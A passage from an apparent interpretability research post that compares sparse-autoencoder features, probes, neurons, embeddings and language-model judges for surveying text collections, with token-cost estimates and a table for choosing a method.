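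One participant in the discussion with Marks thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate hypotheses better than methods that don't need access to a model's activations. Marks mentioned an exercise in which researchers audited a model by searching its training data. Semantic search was a good alternative to SAEs, and he concluded that training data is easier to understand by ordinary means than he had thought.

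### What the methods cost

Jiang and colleagues report that finding differences with a language model alone takes 2 to 8 times as many tokens as finding them with features. The count includes the tokens used to relabel features. The ratio is highest when there are many collections, because the language-model baselines reread the replies for every comparison.

The ratio covers only the tokens used to produce hypotheses. The hypotheses still have to be checked, which takes the same number of tokens whichever method proposed them. The first row of the table below repeats Jiang and Sun's estimate for three target models. Suppose the average reply has 300 tokens and a judge checks ten hypotheses per target model on the 10,000 replies from all ten models. The judge reads 3 million tokens per target if it checks all ten hypotheses each time it reads a reply, or 30 million if it rereads the reply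 for each hypothesis.

| Work included | Features | Language model alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing hypotheses | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 7.2 |
| Plus one check of each reply for all hypotheses | 12.5 million | 34.3 million | 2.7 |
| Plus a separate check for each hypothesis | 93.5 million | 115.3 million | 1.2 |

Thorough checking removes most of the saving. A researcher can keep more of it by checking only a random sample of replies, which is usually enough when the differences are large.

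Like features, stored summaries or descriptions of each text can be reused for later comparisons without rereading the originals. But a stored summary only helps with later questions that the instructions for writing it happened to cover.

A probe for a known concept is cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated training text, so 144 of them cost less than one cent. The probe then needs the same pass through the reader model as the SAE, and running both at once adds almost no computation. But adding a probe later requires a new pass unless the researcher saved the full activations, which take up far more space than sparse features.

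Dense embeddings take less compute than the other methods for finding texts on a similar subject, and a keyword count takes even less. Neither needs a large reader model, and for a distinctive phrase the keyword count will also be the most accurate.

### Other dictionaries, including the model's own neurons

Another way to build a dictionary, besides training an SAE, is to train a separate direction for each concept. Wu and colleagues did this with generated texts for about 16,000 concepts from Gemma Scope's labels. Anyone can add a concept to such a dictionary without retraining the rest, but the method can't discover concepts, and their list came from an SAE. A survey could use both, with SAE features to find concepts to look for and trained directions to count them.

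If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, a survey might not need a trained dictionary. Researchers could use the neurons of any open model as soon as its developer released it, and two researchers with the same model would be measuring the same variables. With SAEs, changing only the random seed changes many of the features.

The most relevant test is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their descriptions and their effect on the model's output. Without labelled examples, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. So neurons, like SAE features, seem most useful when nobody has labelled data. The test covered only harmful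 text, which is again a concept known in advance.

Some of the arguments for neurons also don't apply to surveys. A survey counts the text that makes a neuron fire, so the coherent output of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron doesn't help. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". That history explains the neuron, but counting its firings would combine a spelling pattern with home repairs. His neuron for the *Titanic* also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines.

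A high threshold would remove many of these weaker firings. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Strong positive and strong negative values can mean different things, so each neuron would need two columns in the document-by-feature matrix.

The matrix would also be much fuller. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, keeping the strongest 320 neurons per layer for each token left predictions nearly unchanged. Over 40 layers, that would be 12,800 values per token, about a hundred times the Llama SAE's 121 active features. Qwen may even be a favorable case, since it needed about 8% of its neurons by this standard, while inneratom-ai found that Gemma 3 models need between 21.5% and 37.9%. A survey could use one layer or a higher threshold, but researchers would then have to check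 that the remaining neurons still detect what the survey needs.

### Choosing a method for the task

| Task | Reasonable first choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept, labelled examples available | Probe | May learn an accident in the examples |
| Known concept, no examples | Language model that checks each text | Expensive for a large collection |
| Unknown concept | Features and a language model, used separately | Long lists of candidates to check |
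| Many comparisons of the same texts | Stored features | Limited to what the dictionary contains |
| Evidence that a reader can trace | Features, with the passages where they fire | The marked token may not be the cause |

Running both methods is worthwhile for an unknown concept because they miss different things, but each should first be run without the other's suggestions. If the collection fits in a single language model prompt, features add less, and the effort of setting up a 70-billion-parameter reader is hard to justify.

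Traceable evidence matters most when someone may challenge a result. A feature's value can be recomputed from the same text, model and SAE, whereas a language model's list of findings can change when the documents are given in a different order. A language model can quote a passage to support its answer, and software can confirm that the quotation is genuine, but this doesn't prove that the passage produced the answer. With a feature, a researcher can delete the passage and measure how far the activation falls.
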